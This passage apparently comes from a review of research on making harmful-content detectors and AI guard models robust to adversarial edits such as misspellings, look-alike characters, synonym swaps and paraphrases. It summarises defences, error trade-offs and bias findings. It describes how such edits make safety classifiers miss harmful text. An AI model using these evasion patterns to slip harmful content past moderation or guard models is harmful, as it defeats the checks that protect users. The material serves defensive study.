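Adversarial training raises F1 by about 4.5 points under both known and new attacks. Most of this gain comes from training the detectors. Training the weight network this way too adds 1.6 points under known attacks and 0.7 under ExplainDrive. For a single detector, adversarial training may help much less against an unseen attack. Adversarially trained BERT alone had an attack success rate of 30.67% under ExplainDrive, compared with 31.91% in the first experiment for the version of LLM-SGA without adversarial training, though the two experiments may not be fully comparable.

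The variance prior adds only 0.9 points of F1 under known attacks and 1.2 under ExplainDrive. It is partly interchangeable with the learned network, since either one alone comes within about a point of the full system. Using both gains only 1.3 to 1.7 points over fixed weights. A platform that wants a simpler system could keep the five detectors and the adversarial training, use fixed weights, and lose little F1 on this dataset.

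The prior does have one advantage over the more obvious choice of favouring confident scores, meaning those far from the threshold. When Chai and colleagues tried a prior of that kind, the F1 score was 83.90% under known attacks, almost the same as with no prior, and 81.16% under ExplainDrive, only slightly better than with no prior. This fits their argument that confidence is a poor guide under attack, because an adversarial text can make a detector confidently wrong.

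### Fixed detectors and the costs of the full system

A platform that doesn't want to retrain detectors already in use, especially large ones, can leave them unchanged and train only the weight network. Chai and colleagues report that ARHOCD kept its advantage over other methods in this setting and in an image classification task. But on PHEME, most of the benefit of adversarial training came from the detectors, so a platform that keeps them fixed should expect a smaller improvement.

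Running the system also takes a lot of computation. With five rephrasings and five detectors, each post needs 30 scores as well as a response from the language model. A platform could reserve the system for posts that a faster detector can't classify confidently, but it would then miss edited posts that the faster detector confidently labels harmless.

Chai and colleagues acknowledge that some attacks remain harder to defend against than others, and that technical measures may need support from other ways of managing content. They didn't study fairness or transparency, though they cite earlier work in which making a model more robust conflicted with making it transparent. Fairness matters for the weights in particular, because the prior shifts weight away from rephrasings on which the detectors disagree, whether or not their scores are wrong. If the detectors disagree more about posts in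 a dialect that was rare in their training data, this shift will affect those posts more.

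## Training a detector to score equivalent texts alike

ARHOCD rephrases every post and runs five detectors because a single detector gives equivalent texts different scores. A platform could instead train one detector to give equivalent texts more similar scores. Each new post would then need only one run of the detector and no rewriting by a language model.

### Two training signals

Adversarial training adds edited texts to the training data, each with the label of the clean text it came from. Suppose an attack turns the clean text x, whose correct label is y, into x′. If ℓ measures the error in a score, training minimises the average of

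L_adv = ℓ(F(x), y) + ℓ(F(x′), y)

Bespalov, Bhabesh and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Building a Robust Toxicity Predictor*, apply this loss to detectors of toxic comments and tweets.

Consistency training penalises differences between the scores of equivalent texts and needs no labels. In the version that Pinneri and Louizos (2025) propose in *Guarding the Meaning*, n versions of a text have scores p₁ to p_n, and training moves every score towards a common target p̂, such as their mean:

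L_con = (|p₁ − p̂| + … + |p_n − p̂|) / n

The table compares the two losses for the insult from the first section and its word swap ("nitwit" for "idiot"). Here ℓ is the negative natural logarithm of the probability given to the correct label, and p̂ is the mean.

| Scores for clean text and word swap | L_adv | L_con |
|---|---|---|
| 0.91 and 0.42 (before training) | 0.96 | 0.245 |
| 0.90 and 0.90 | 0.21 | 0 |
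| 0.10 and 0.10 | 4.61 | 0 |

The last row shows the weakness of consistency training. A detector that misses both versions has a perfect consistency loss, while adversarial training penalises it heavily. But adversarial training needs a labelled text and an attack to edit it, whereas consistency training can use any post and any paraphrase of it, including the many posts nobody has labelled.

Adversarial training requires only that the edited text still be harmful, while consistency training also assumes that it is as harmful as the original. Either method can teach a detector to ignore edits that should change its verdict.

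### Unseen attacks after adversarial training

The experiments by Bespalov and colleagues date from 2023. Their attack, ToxicTrap, combines misspellings, look-alike characters and synonyms, and is designed only to make toxic texts pass as harmless. The table shows the results for a BERT detector that classifies tweets as hateful, offensive or neither.

| Attacks used in training | ToxicTrap's success rate | F1 on unedited tweets |
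|---|---|---|
| None | 72% | 0.730 |
| ToxicTrap | 11% | 0.738 |
| Five other attacks | 6% | 0.685 |

Training on five other attacks protected the detector better than training on ToxicTrap itself, though it lowered performance on ordinary tweets. Only ToxicTrap's combination of edits was new to the detector, although Bespalov and colleagues call the attack "unseen" in the last row. The five attacks included TextBugger, which makes the same kinds of character edit, and another attack that takes synonyms from the same source as ToxicTrap.

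Adversarial training also helped much less on other data. On a large collection of Wikipedia comments, ToxicTrap succeeded about 99% of the time against detectors without this training. Training on ToxicTrap lowered this only to 60% for a detector with two labels and 72% for one with six.

Salman, Islam and colleagues (2026) give a clearer test of new kinds of edit in *Johnny Still Receives Spam SMS*. They trained a BERT spam detector on messages with inserted or invisible characters, then tested it on edits it hadn't seen. The table shows the share of edited spam messages it caught.

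| Edit | No adversarial training | Trained on two other edits | Trained on all the edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deleted characters | 95.2% | 98.5% | 98.7% |
| Changed spacing | 94.1% | 96.4% | 98.7% |
| Look-alike characters | 41.3% | 79.7% | 99.5% |

Training on two edits achieved 66% of the possible improvement on look-alike characters and 50% on changed spacing. Salman and colleagues conclude that robustness transfers almost completely within a family of edits and much less to look-alikes, but the original detector already caught most of the spam with deleted characters or changed spacing, which left little to improve. Their warning about look-alikes is still reasonable, because the trained detector missed a fifth of the spam that used them.

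All the edited messages used for training were spam, so the detector may also have learned that odd characters indicate spam. That would help in a test containing only spam, but could cause false alarms on harmless messages that have them.

Training against one attack seems to help less against attacks that differ more from it. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) covers models that rank search results or rate a chatbot's answers. Training against word swaps made these models more robust to other ways of choosing the swaps, but didn't reliably help when an attacker inserted new content. For one type of ranking model, stronger training sometimes coincided with worse results against inserted content.

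Training on several attacks at once is a sensible precaution. In *destroR* (2025), a study of Bangla text classifiers, each of five attacks succeeded least often after this combined training, but the differences were small. A paraphrasing attack succeeded 14.1% of the time after training on all the attacks, compared with 16.4% after training on paraphrases alone. *destroR* also claims that training on one attack weakens others, but it did not yet have results for models without adversarial training, so the size of that benefit is unknown.

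### Attacks as training environments

Ordinary adversarial training pools all the edited texts and lowers the average error. A detector can then do well on average by relying on a cue that works against most of the training attacks but fails against a new one. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019) introduced a training method that instead looks for cues that are equally reliable in every training environment. An environment is usually a source of data, such as one website, but each attack could in principle be a separate environment.

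Suppose a detector can rely on one of two cues. A particular insult gives the right verdict for 95% of clean texts but only 70% of texts after word swaps. A general sign of hostility gives the right verdict for 80% of both. If half the training texts are clean and half have word swaps, ordinary training selects the insult, which is right 82.5% of the time on average. But a verdict based on the insult should be less confident after word swaps. The best raw score for a cue that is right with probability q is ln(q / (1 − q)). For the insult, this is 2.9 in clean text and 0.8 after word swaps. For the general sign, it is 1.4 in both environments.

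The practical form of the method penalises this kind of mismatch. Let f be the detector's raw score, before conversion to a number from 0 to 1, and R_e(f) its average error in environment e. Training minimises

Σ over e of [R_e(f) + λ × (slope of R_e(w × f) at w = 1)²]

The multiplier w, which scales the scores, stays at 1. If the slope is zero in every environment, slightly raising or lowering w wouldn't reduce the error in any of them. The constant λ sets how much the slope counts relative to the error.

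Researchers have tested invariant risk minimisation on text, but apparently not with attacks as the environments. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues, 2026) used environments that differed in how strongly a misleading cue predicted the label. In one experiment, an inserted word matched the label 70% of the time in the first training environment and 90% in the second, but never in the test. Across three datasets and three kinds of misleading cue, the method was 6.9 to 58.1 percentage points more accurate than ordinary training when the cue reversed, but 2.2 to 11.7 points less accurate when the cue stayed reliable.

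According to Grunenwald and colleagues, earlier studies found little benefit when the environments occurred naturally, as genres do, and more when researchers built them to expose a known bias. Attacks resemble the built environments because each one deliberately breaks certain cues. But a cue that survives every attack used in training can still fail under a new one.

The experiments closest to harm detection used toxic comments. *An Invariant Learning Characterization of Controlled Text Generation* (2023) proposes using different sources of toxic text, such as Reddit and Twitter, as environments. In *Fairness and Robustness in Invariant Learning*, Adragna, Madras and colleagues (2020) varied how strongly toxicity correlated with mentions of a particular group, then reversed the correlation in the test data. Invariant learning raised accuracy from 48% to 58% on comments about Black people.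 The gains were smaller on comments about Muslim and LGBTQ people, and accuracy did not improve on comments about neurodiverse people.

The detector in that study had partly switched to relying on comment length, which was equally predictive in both training environments. Misspellings and word swaps would also barely change a text's length, so a detector trained on those attacks could come to rely on length too, and anyone could then evade it by writing a longer or shorter post.

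Having too few attacks to train on is another problem. *On the Connection between Invariant Learning and Adversarial Training for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2022) cites a proof that the practical method can still rely on unstable cues when there are too few environments, and other work showing that it can fail badly even in simple cases.

For images, Ibrahim, Guille-Escuret and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Out-of-Distribution Adversarial Robustness*, did treat attacks as separate environments. They used a related method that penalises unequal errors across the attacks:

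L = average error + β × variance of the errors across attacks

An image counted as correct only if the model withstood every attack in a set, including some it hadn't trained on. On a standard collection of small photographs, accuracy was 23.5%, compared with 16.9% for the best existing method. On handwritten digits, it rose from 3.4% to 25.9%. The models often became slightly worse on unedited images and the easier attacks, so this favours the worst case over the average. Text attacks may be a harder test, because misspelling and paraphrasing have less in common than different ways of changing pixels do.

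### Consistency training for guard models

A guard model is a language model trained to judge whether prompts or responses are safe. Pinneri and Louizos found that merely rewording a chatbot's response can change a guard model's verdict. One guard model gave "I am sorry, I cannot answer that" a safety score of 0.98, but "I cannot engage in unsafe conversations" only 0.41. Unlike with a harm detector, a high score here means safe.

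Their training method has five steps:

1. A small language model, Qwen 1.5 4B, writes responses to prompts from ToxiGen, a collection of machine-generated statements about minority groups.
2. The same model rephrases each response several times.
3. It then judges whether each paraphrase means the same as the original, and the researchers discard those it rejects.
4. The guard model scores every version, and a formula turns the scores into one target.
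5. Training adjusts a small set of added weights to bring each score closer to the target.

The formula in the fourth step is what Pinneri and Louizos call skew-aware. It first converts each safety score p to ln(p / (1 − p)), which spreads out scores near 0 and 1. It then uses the quartiles Q₁, Q₂ and Q₃ of the converted scores to measure how lopsided they are:

skewness = (Q₃ + Q₁ − 2Q₂) / (Q₃ − Q₁)

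If a few paraphrases look much safer than the rest, the skewness is positive and the target is a low score, such as the 25th percentile. If a few look much less safe, the target is a high score, such as the 75th percentile. If the scores are roughly symmetrical, the target is slightly below the median, such as the 40th percentile.

Suppose five versions of a harmful response have safety scores of 0.30, 0.35, 0.40, 0.80 and 0.95. Their mean is 0.56, so training towards it would teach the guard model that all five are safe. The skewness is 0.79 and the 25th percentile is 0.35, so the skew-aware target keeps the verdict unsafe.

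The rule can also fail in the opposite direction. If only one or two paraphrases of a harmful response score as unsafe, the formula treats those scores as outliers and trains the model to score every version as safe. Pinneri and Louizos describe the rule as conservative, but it mostly follows the larger group of scores, and without labels there is no way to check whether that group is right.

### Label flips and accuracy

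Pinneri and Louizos measure consistency by the label flip rate, the share of responses for which at least one paraphrase changes the model's verdict. The rate rises with the number of paraphrases. If each of ten paraphrases independently had a 5% chance of changing the verdict, the rate would be about 40%.

They calculate the rate separately for responses that the model scored as clearly unsafe (up to 0.25), ambiguous, or clearly safe (0.75 and above), then average the three rates. The table shows this average before and after training for all six guard models. It also shows the flip rate for all responses scored below 0.5, and accuracy on BeaverTails, a set of responses that people labeled for safety.

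| Guard model | Average flip rate | Flip rate, scored below 0.5 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 44.53% → 24.66% | 59% → 50% | 72.5% → 74.5% |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 50.91% → 18.18% | 79% → 37% | 68.7% → 72.0% |
| Granite Guardian 3.1 8B | 27.87% → 9.14% | 80% → 65% | 80.8% → 82.9% |
| Granite Guardian 3.1 2B | 28.36% → 15.21% | 67% → 47% | 79.9% → 79.8% |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 29.82% → 15.65% | 59% → 36% | 47.7% → 49.1% |
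| ShieldGemma 2B | 34.99% → 6.54% | 64% → 34% | 48.0% → 49.1% |

All six models became more consistent by the main measure, and five became more accurate. Accuracy rose by an average of 1.6 percentage points; the paper's figure of about 2.5% is a relative increase. The results for Llama Guard 3 8B contain a small discrepancy, since the three rates the paper lists after training average 27.84% instead of 24.66%.

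However, the average flip rate exaggerates the improvement because it can fall without any verdict changing. Pinneri and Louizos show this with temperature scaling, which makes a model's scores more or less extreme but never moves one across 0.5. Temperature scaling alone lowered the average flip rate across the six models from 36% to 21% by moving responses between the three ranges.

The column for responses scored below 0.5 doesn't have this problem, and its improvements are mostly smaller. For half of the responses that the trained Llama Guard 3 8B labeled unsafe, it still labeled at least one paraphrase safe. Flips from safe to unsafe became slightly more common in five of the six models but stayed below 4%.

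A detector can be consistent without being accurate. After training, the 2B version of ShieldGemma had the lowest average flip rate of any model, but only 49% of its verdicts were correct on a test with two possible answers.

To test new kinds of wording, Pinneri and Louizos had responses rephrased in Shakespearean English, legal language, an overly dramatic style and pirate talk. Of the 18 flip rates (three ranges for each of six models), 14 improved. Those for clearly unsafe responses fell in every model, including from 58% to 37% for Llama Guard 3 8B. The exceptions were:

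| Guard model | Range | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B | Clearly safe | 6.5% | 10.0% |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | Clearly safe | 13.3% | 17.0% |
| Granite Guardian 3.1 8B | Clearly safe | 18.9% | 26.9% |
| Granite Guardian 3.1 8B | Ambiguous | 68.9% | 72.0% |

The benefit carried over to unfamiliar styles, but unevenly. In every model, more than half of the ambiguous responses still had a paraphrase that changed the verdict.

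### Targets based on the mean

Pinneri and Louizos also trained the models towards the mean of each set of scores. This often gave the lowest flip rates, but lowered accuracy by about 1% in relative terms. They found that training towards the mean tended to push scores towards "safe", and some models no longer gave any response a clearly unsafe score. A model that scores nearly everything as safe will have a low flip rate because its labels rarely change. Using the median had similar problems.

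LLM-SGA also takes a mean, but it does so when classifying a post rather than during training. Misleadingly mild versions can distort the mean in both cases, but during classification this affects only the result for that post. Training towards a distorted mean changes the model, so a mistake on one set of paraphrases can alter how it classifies other texts.

The result therefore doesn't show that LLM-SGA is generally biased towards "harmless", or that the skew-aware formula would work better at test time. If one blunt rephrasing reveals the harm in an evasive post, the formula would treat that rephrasing's score as an outlier, while the mean would still give it some weight.

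### How equivalent the paraphrases are

Consistency training depends on the paraphrases meaning the same as the original. Pinneri and Louizos tested their judge on 1,379 pairs of sentences that people had rated for similarity, counting a pair as equivalent if it scored at least 4 out of 5. By that standard, only 64% of the pairs the judge accepted were equivalent, and it accepted 57% of all the equivalent pairs.

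The paper's main text gives a precision of over 90%, but the judge reached that level only when the researchers kept just its most confident answers. With that filter, it found fewer than 7% of the equivalent pairs. The researchers describe the filter as optional, so the quality of the training data is uncertain.

The judge's precision was probably higher than 64% in the actual experiment, since only a quarter of the test pairs were equivalent. If 80% of the generated paraphrases were equivalent and the judge made errors at the same rates, about 96% of those it accepted would be equivalent. However, a flawed paraphrase is usually close in meaning to the original, which makes it harder to reject than an unrelated sentence.

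One pair from the tests on unfamiliar styles shows what can happen when two texts are not quite equivalent. "They are required to return to their respective national jurisdictions" could come from a legal document, while "They should go back to their own country" is a common hostile remark. Llama Guard 3 8B scored them 0.50 and 0.02 before training, and 0.19 and 0.06 after. The model became more consistent, but it may have done so by treating a neutral sentence as unsafe.

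Pinneri and Louizos also say they studied natural variation in wording, not adversarial attacks. They did not search for paraphrases that would fool the trained models, so the remaining flips are a lower bound on what a determined attacker could find.

### Switching off attention heads

Another way to change a detector is to find and disable the parts that an attack exploits, which requires no further training. Furniturewala and Zubiaga (2025) tried this in *Towards Inclusive Toxic Content Moderation* with attention heads, the units in a language model that determine how much each token influences the others. BERT and RoBERTa each have 144 of them.

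They first edited texts with a white-box attack that swaps words. They then set the output of one head at a time to zero and measured how the detector's error changed on the edited texts. They considered a head vulnerable if this reduced the error. The table shows the results of disabling the two most vulnerable heads. Jigsaw consists of comments written by people. The attack figures cover only texts that the original detector had misclassified after the attack, so the original detector's accuracy on them is about zero.

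| Detector and data | Clean accuracy, before → after | Under attack, two heads disabled | Under attack, adversarial training | Under attack, edited texts added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, Jigsaw | 94.9% → 94.7% | 66% | 43% | 66% |
| RoBERTa, Jigsaw | 94.5% → 93.9% | 73% | 69% | 59% |
| BERT, ToxiGen | 82.3% → 81.4% | 29% | 35% | 45% |
| RoBERTa, ToxiGen | 86.2% → 85.5% | 30% | 39% | 59% |

The "adversarial training" column is for a version that shifts word vectors during training instead of editing the text. The last column is for the kind of adversarial training described at the start of this section.

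Disabling heads worked best on Jigsaw, while adding edited texts worked best on ToxiGen. Adding edited texts also lowered clean accuracy on Jigsaw by 6 to 11 percentage points, but not on ToxiGen. According to Furniturewala and Zubiaga, the best method differs because on Jigsaw the detectors rely mostly on one head, which the attack exploits, whereas on ToxiGen they rely on many.

The Jigsaw results look much worse for moderation when toxic and harmless comments are counted separately. Only 8% of the comments in the test were toxic, and the attack also made harmless comments look toxic. Of the 5,026 edited comments that fooled BERT, at most 583 were toxic. A detector that labeled every comment harmless would catch no toxic comments but still classify at least 88% of those 5,026 correctly, compared with 66% for BERT with two attention heads disabled.

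Furniturewala and Zubiaga also repeated the test with different shares of toxic text, which makes it possible to estimate the effect on each class. If disabling the heads changes accuracy by t points on toxic texts and h points on harmless ones, then with a toxic share s the overall change is

change = s × t + (1 − s) × h

Solving this for the results at 10% and 90% toxic text gives:

| Detector and data | Edited toxic texts recovered | Edited harmless texts recovered | Accuracy on clean toxic texts |
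|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, Jigsaw | 0% | 74% | 21 points lower |
| RoBERTa, Jigsaw | 0% | 97% | 41 points lower |
| BERT, ToxiGen | 13% | 34% | 2 points lower |
| RoBERTa, ToxiGen | 40% | 26% | 1 point higher |

On Jigsaw, disabling the heads recovered essentially none of the toxic comments that had evaded detection, and it made the detectors miss many unedited toxic comments that they used to catch. Overall accuracy fell only slightly despite these misses, because toxic comments are rare in the test. Furniturewala and Zubiaga conclude that these heads mainly detect toxicity, so disabling them makes the detector pass more text of every kind. Only RoBERTa on ToxiGen recovered a substantial share of evasive toxic text without missing more unedited toxic text.

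They also tested Llama Guard 2, a guard model with eight billion parameters. Disabling one of its 1,024 heads raised accuracy on edited ToxiGen texts from 3% to 41%. They didn't measure the effect on unedited texts, although the paper's abstract suggests it was small.

The benefit also differed between the groups that the texts were about. With BERT on Jigsaw, disabling two heads recovered 50% of the edited comments about Black people and 90% of those about Hindus, though fewer than 30 comments were about Hindus. On ToxiGen, recovery ranged from 10% for statements about Chinese people to 43% for those about Native Americans. Furniturewala and Zubiaga attribute such gaps to how individual heads process content about each group. The mix of comments could also explain part of the gaps on Jigsaw. In a similar collection, Adragna and colleagues found that 28% of comments about Black people were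 labelled toxic, compared with 11% overall. If disabling the heads recovers only harmless comments, groups that attract more abuse will benefit least.

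## Small edits that do change whether a text is harmful

Training a detector to score two texts alike only helps if the texts are equivalent. Two texts can share almost all their words even though only one of them is harmful. In each pair below, the edit adds or replaces at most two words.

| Edit | Harmful | Harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Negation | You deserve to get hurt. | You don't deserve to get hurt. |
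| Quotation | Girls can't code. | "Girls can't code" is nonsense. |
| Counter-speech | Immigrants should go home. | Stop saying immigrants should go home. |
| Reclaimed term | They're such nerds. | We're such nerds. |
| Changed target | I can't stand immigrants. | I can't stand mornings. |

Counter-speech is a reply that opposes a hateful message, often while repeating it. A reclaimed term is an insult that its targets have adopted for themselves. "Nerds" is a mild example, but slurs are reclaimed too.

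### Two opposite errors

Suppose a detector F has classified a text x correctly, and someone edits x into x′. Let O(x) be the label that careful human readers would give. Chen, Ji and Evans (2022), in *Balanced Adversarial Training*, name two ways in which F can then go wrong:

- **Fickle:** the verdict changes although the right label hasn't, so F(x′) ≠ F(x) but O(x′) = O(x).
- **Obstinate:** the verdict stays the same although the right label has changed, so F(x′) = F(x) but O(x′) ≠ O(x).

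The adversarial texts in earlier sections all exploit fickleness, where a detector changes its verdict after an edit that doesn't change whether the text is harmful. Obstinacy is the opposite error, where the detector keeps its verdict after an edit that does. It can cause both false alarms and missed threats. A detector that ignores "don't" may flag the reassurance "You don't deserve to get hurt", or it may pass the threat "You deserve to get hurt" because it learned to pass the reassurance.

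### Why no single radius works

Many defences make the verdict constant within some distance of each text, such as three changed words. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, explain why this can replace one error with the other. They call a distance aligned with human judgement if every input with the same label as x is closer to x than any input with a different label. Word edits fail this test, as the insult from the first section shows:

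| Text | Word edits from the original | Right verdict |
|---|---|---|
| You are an idiot and nobody wants you here. | 0 | Harmful |
| You are not an idiot and everybody wants you here. | 2 | Harmless |
| You aren't very bright, and we'd all be happier if you left. | 9 | Harmful |

Any radius wide enough to cover the rephrasing therefore also covers the friendly sentence.

The argument assumes that people agree on the labels and that the radius applies equally to every kind of edit. A detector that matched human judgement everywhere would make neither of the two errors, so the argument doesn't imply that every detector must make one. Finding a perfectly aligned distance is as hard as solving the classification task, because a defender who had one could keep one labelled example of each class and give every new text the label of the nearest example.

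Tramèr and colleagues tested the argument on images of handwritten digits. They changed an average of about 26 pixels per image to turn one digit into another. For 55 of 100 images, at least 70% of the human judges agreed on a new digit. An ordinary network matched people's new labels on 80% of these images, while five networks with defences matched them on only 27% to 58%.

Certified defences can fail in the same way. One proof guaranteed that a network would keep the correct label on at least 87% of test images under changes of up to 0.4 per pixel. The network agreed with people only 12% of the time on 50 images that a researcher edited by hand within that limit. The proof was valid, but it only guaranteed that the network would keep the original label, and the edits had changed which label people gave the images.

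Ordinary test data can hide this problem because it rarely contains two nearly identical inputs with different labels. Adding rotated and shifted digits to the training data reduced the excessive invariance, but networks trained to withstand large changes still did worse than the undefended network.

### Synonyms and antonyms

Chen and colleagues looked for the same trade-off in text. They trained BERT and RoBERTa with SAFER's random synonym swaps, then tested them against two attacks. The first replaced any number of words with synonyms and succeeded if the model's prediction changed. The second replaced a single word with an antonym and succeeded if the prediction stayed the same.

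The experiments used two tasks in which an antonym is likely to change the correct label. In MNLI, the model classifies whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In QQP, it labels two questions as duplicates or not. The table shows attack success rates for BERT.

| Training | MNLI, synonyms | MNLI, antonyms | QQP, synonyms | QQP, antonyms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 36.6% | 57.5% | 21.2% | 44.9% |
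| Adversarial training on synonyms | 21.7% | 56.5% | 14.7% | 36.3% |
| SAFER | 10.6% | 63.3% | 4.8% | 50.1% |
| Balanced adversarial training | 25.7% | 34.3% | 15.7% | 16.2% |

SAFER gave the best protection against synonym attacks but made BERT more vulnerable to antonym attacks. RoBERTa showed the same pattern, and the success rate of antonym attacks on MNLI rose from 56% to 67%. Ordinary adversarial training didn't make BERT more vulnerable to antonym attacks, and it raised their success rate against RoBERTa by only one or two percentage points. The trade-off therefore seems to depend on how strongly training enforces invariance.

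The synonym lists may also be part of the cause. Chen and colleagues built them from words with similar vectors, which can include opposites, so SAFER may have trained the models to ignore some changes that reverse the meaning.

Balanced adversarial training uses both kinds of edit. For each text x, it makes a synonym version x_f and an antonym version x_o, and adds this penalty to the ordinary training loss:

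λ × max(0, d(x, x_f) + m − d(x, x_o))

Here d is the distance between the model's internal vectors for two texts, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. The penalty is zero once the antonym version is further from the original than the synonym version by at least the margin m. This training reduced both error types compared with ordinary training and barely changed accuracy on unedited text, but it lost much of SAFER's protection against synonyms.

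This is only indirect evidence about harm detection. Chen and colleagues assumed that an antonym changes the label, which isn't always true. When they added or removed "not" instead, they found a trade-off on QQP but no significant one on MNLI. They also tried toxic comments, but left them out because adding toxic words already fooled the models almost every time, so training could hardly have made them do worse.

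### HateCheck

*HateCheck* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2020) directly tests such distinctions for hate speech. It has 3,728 short texts, divided into 18 hateful groups and 11 harmless ones. The researchers wrote each harmless text as a contrast to a hateful one, with as few changes as possible. They used interviews with staff at 16 organisations that deal with online hate to help choose what to test. The table shows the percentage of texts that three detectors classified correctly in late 2020 and early 2021.

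| Type of text | BERT | Perspective | SiftNinja |
|---|---|---|---|
| All hateful texts | 75.5 | 89.5 | 9.0 |
| Negated hate ("No immigrant deserves to die") | 12.8 | 3.8 | 96.2 |
| Counter-speech that quotes hate | 26.6 | 15.6 | 79.8 |
| Reclaimed slurs | 39.5 | 28.4 | 18.5 |
| Neutral mentions of a group | 20.6 | 84.1 | 100 |
| Positive statements about a group | 21.7 | 54.0 | 100 |

BERT and Perspective flagged text that contained hostile words, mostly regardless of whether other words reversed their meaning. SiftNinja, another commercial detector, did well on most of the tests that used harmless text, but only because it labeled nearly everything harmless.

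Newer detectors do much better. In *Classification is a RAG problem*, Willats, Pennington and colleagues (2025) ran HateCheck in April and May 2025. OpenAI's moderation service caught every hateful text and flagged 2% of the harmless ones when they counted just its hate categories. Llama Guard 3 flagged 3% of the harmless texts but missed 19% of the hateful ones. Perspective also missed 19% of the hateful texts, and it flagged 21% of the harmless ones.

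Across all its harm categories, OpenAI's detector flagged 413 of the 1,165 harmless texts. Some of those flags may be reasonable, because HateCheck labels personal abuse such as "You make me sick" as non-hateful. But only 192 of the harmless texts attack individuals, objects or unprotected groups, so at least 221 of the flagged texts were of other kinds, such as those with negation, quotation or harmless swearing.

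*Same Sentence, Different Construct* (Wang and Song, 2026) tested four language models on HateCheck in September 2026, and they also scored between 95% and 97%, averaged over hateful and harmless texts. HateCheck has been public for years, so developers may have trained on it or on similar texts. Röttger and colleagues warn that a good score shows only that a particular weakness is absent. For instance, OpenAI's omni-moderation did poorly on human-written hate speech in the HateBench replication.

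High averages also hide differences between targeted groups. Changing "immigrants" to "mornings" should change the verdict, but replacing one protected group with another should not. Wang and Song filled in each of 325 hateful sentence templates with seven different groups. The verdict varied with the group for 10.5% of the templates with Hy4 Preview, 6.2% with DeepSeek Flash and at most 2.2% with the other two models. Hy4 missed hateful statements about women 8.3 percentage points more often than the same statements about other groups. It treated "I really can't stand women like you" as personal dislike, but the same sentence about trans people as hate speech.

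*HateCheck* also has versions in other languages, though some contrasts don't translate. *Multilingual HateCheck* (2022) covers ten languages but leaves out reclaimed slurs because most of those languages have no direct equivalents. *SEAHateCheck* (2026) extends the tests to Southeast Asian languages.

### Quoted abuse and added hashtags

A fixed test can't include every misleading cue that a detector has picked up from its own training data. *AAA* (Calabrese, Bevilacqua and colleagues, 2021) therefore generates a new test from each detector's training and test posts. Two of its four edits change the correct label and two keep it. The table shows the percentage accuracy of BERT detectors trained on two collections of tweets, Waseem and Davidson.

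| Edit | Right label | Waseem | Davidson |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quote an abusive post inside a comment that doesn't endorse it | Becomes harmless | 35.2 | 4.1 |
| Put an abusive post in front of a harmless one | Becomes abusive | 61.9 | 96.9 |
| Add hashtags typical of abusive posts to a harmless one | Stays harmless | 60.3 | 41.5 |
| Add hashtags typical of harmless posts to an abusive one | Stays abusive | 51.3 | 95.6 |
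| AAA score | | 50.9 | 35.5 |

The AAA score is the geometric mean of the four results, (a × b × c × d)^¼. A detector that gives every text the same verdict fails two tests completely, so its AAA score is zero. The Davidson detector had an F1 score of 95.8% on ordinary test data but recognised only 4% of the quoted posts as harmless.

Detectors with the same ordinary score can perform differently on more specific tests. *Explainable Abuse Detection as Intent Classification and Slot Filling* (2022) trained RoBERTa five times from different random starting points. Two versions with identical F1 scores were 12 points apart on AAA, and another such pair was 20 points apart on HateCheck's test of attacks on individuals.

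Quotation was still difficult for some later language models. According to *A Modular Taxonomy for Hate Speech Definitions* (2025), Llama 3 misclassified 94% of HateCheck's quoted counter-speech, averaged over several definitions of hate speech, and Mistral 77%. In Wang and Song's newer test, MiniMax M3.1 Flash wrongly flagged 27 of the 173 texts, or 16%, even though its explanations identified the hateful phrase as a quotation. In *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech* (2024), Gligorić, Cheng and colleagues reduced such errors by explicitly prompting models to distinguish using harmful words from mentioning them.

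### Who gets falsely accused

Obstinate detectors tend to flag posts by the people that moderation should protect, because those people often mention their identity, quote the abuse they receive or use reclaimed terms. For *Lost in Moderation* (2025), Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues sent about five million queries to five commercial moderation services. All five flagged too much counter-speech, too many reclaimed slurs and too much content related to Black, LGBTQIA+, Jewish and Muslim people. They also missed too much implicit hate speech.

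As with tamper detectors, even a low error rate can cause many false accusations if harmless posts far outnumber harmful ones.

Reclaimed slurs are especially difficult for detectors. *Policy Over Purpose* (Chance and Chang, 2026) tested eight language models and moderation systems on 300 posts that members of the affected communities had labelled as reclaimed or derogatory. Agreement with these labels ranged from −0.10 to 0.30, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. WildGuard, a guard model designed for conversations with chatbots, flagged every reclaimed use. Most of these systems are a few generations old, and the labellers were told to assume that the author belonged to the group, which a platform often can't know.

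Dialect can also affect a detector's verdict even when the message stays the same. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) reviews a 2019 study in which models trained on common hate-speech datasets were up to twice as likely to label tweets in African American English offensive. The labels were part of the problem, because annotators marked fewer of these tweets as offensive when they knew the likely dialect.

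More recently, *Not Safe for All* (2026) tested filters for image generators on prompts in standard American English and on versions of them in five other varieties of English. One filter gave harmless prompts in African American English much higher toxicity scores, while another missed harmful prompts in that dialect. Typos didn't explain the effect, so a defence that only corrects spelling is unlikely to remove it. Calabrese and colleagues acknowledge that AAA doesn't fully measure this bias.

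Reducing one bias can also strengthen another. Calabrese and colleagues tested a BERT detector trained to rely less on 25 identity terms. When they added hashtags containing those terms to harmless posts from the Waseem dataset, it classified 57% of the posts correctly, compared with 50% for ordinary BERT. When they drew the hashtags from all words typical of abusive posts, it classified only 40% correctly, compared with 60% for ordinary BERT.

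### Training on contrasting pairs

The most direct remedy is to train on pairs of similar texts with different labels. People can make such pairs by editing a hateful post just enough to make it harmless, which researchers call counterfactual augmentation. *How Does Counterfactually Augmented Data Impact Models for Social Computing Constructs?* (2021) found that detectors of sexism and hate speech trained this way relied less on irrelevant words.

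But *Counterfactually Augmented Data and Unintended Bias* (2022) found that this training also raised false positive rates on difficult test sets. The detectors gave more weight to the main signs of sexism or hate, but not enough to the context that can make those signs harmless.

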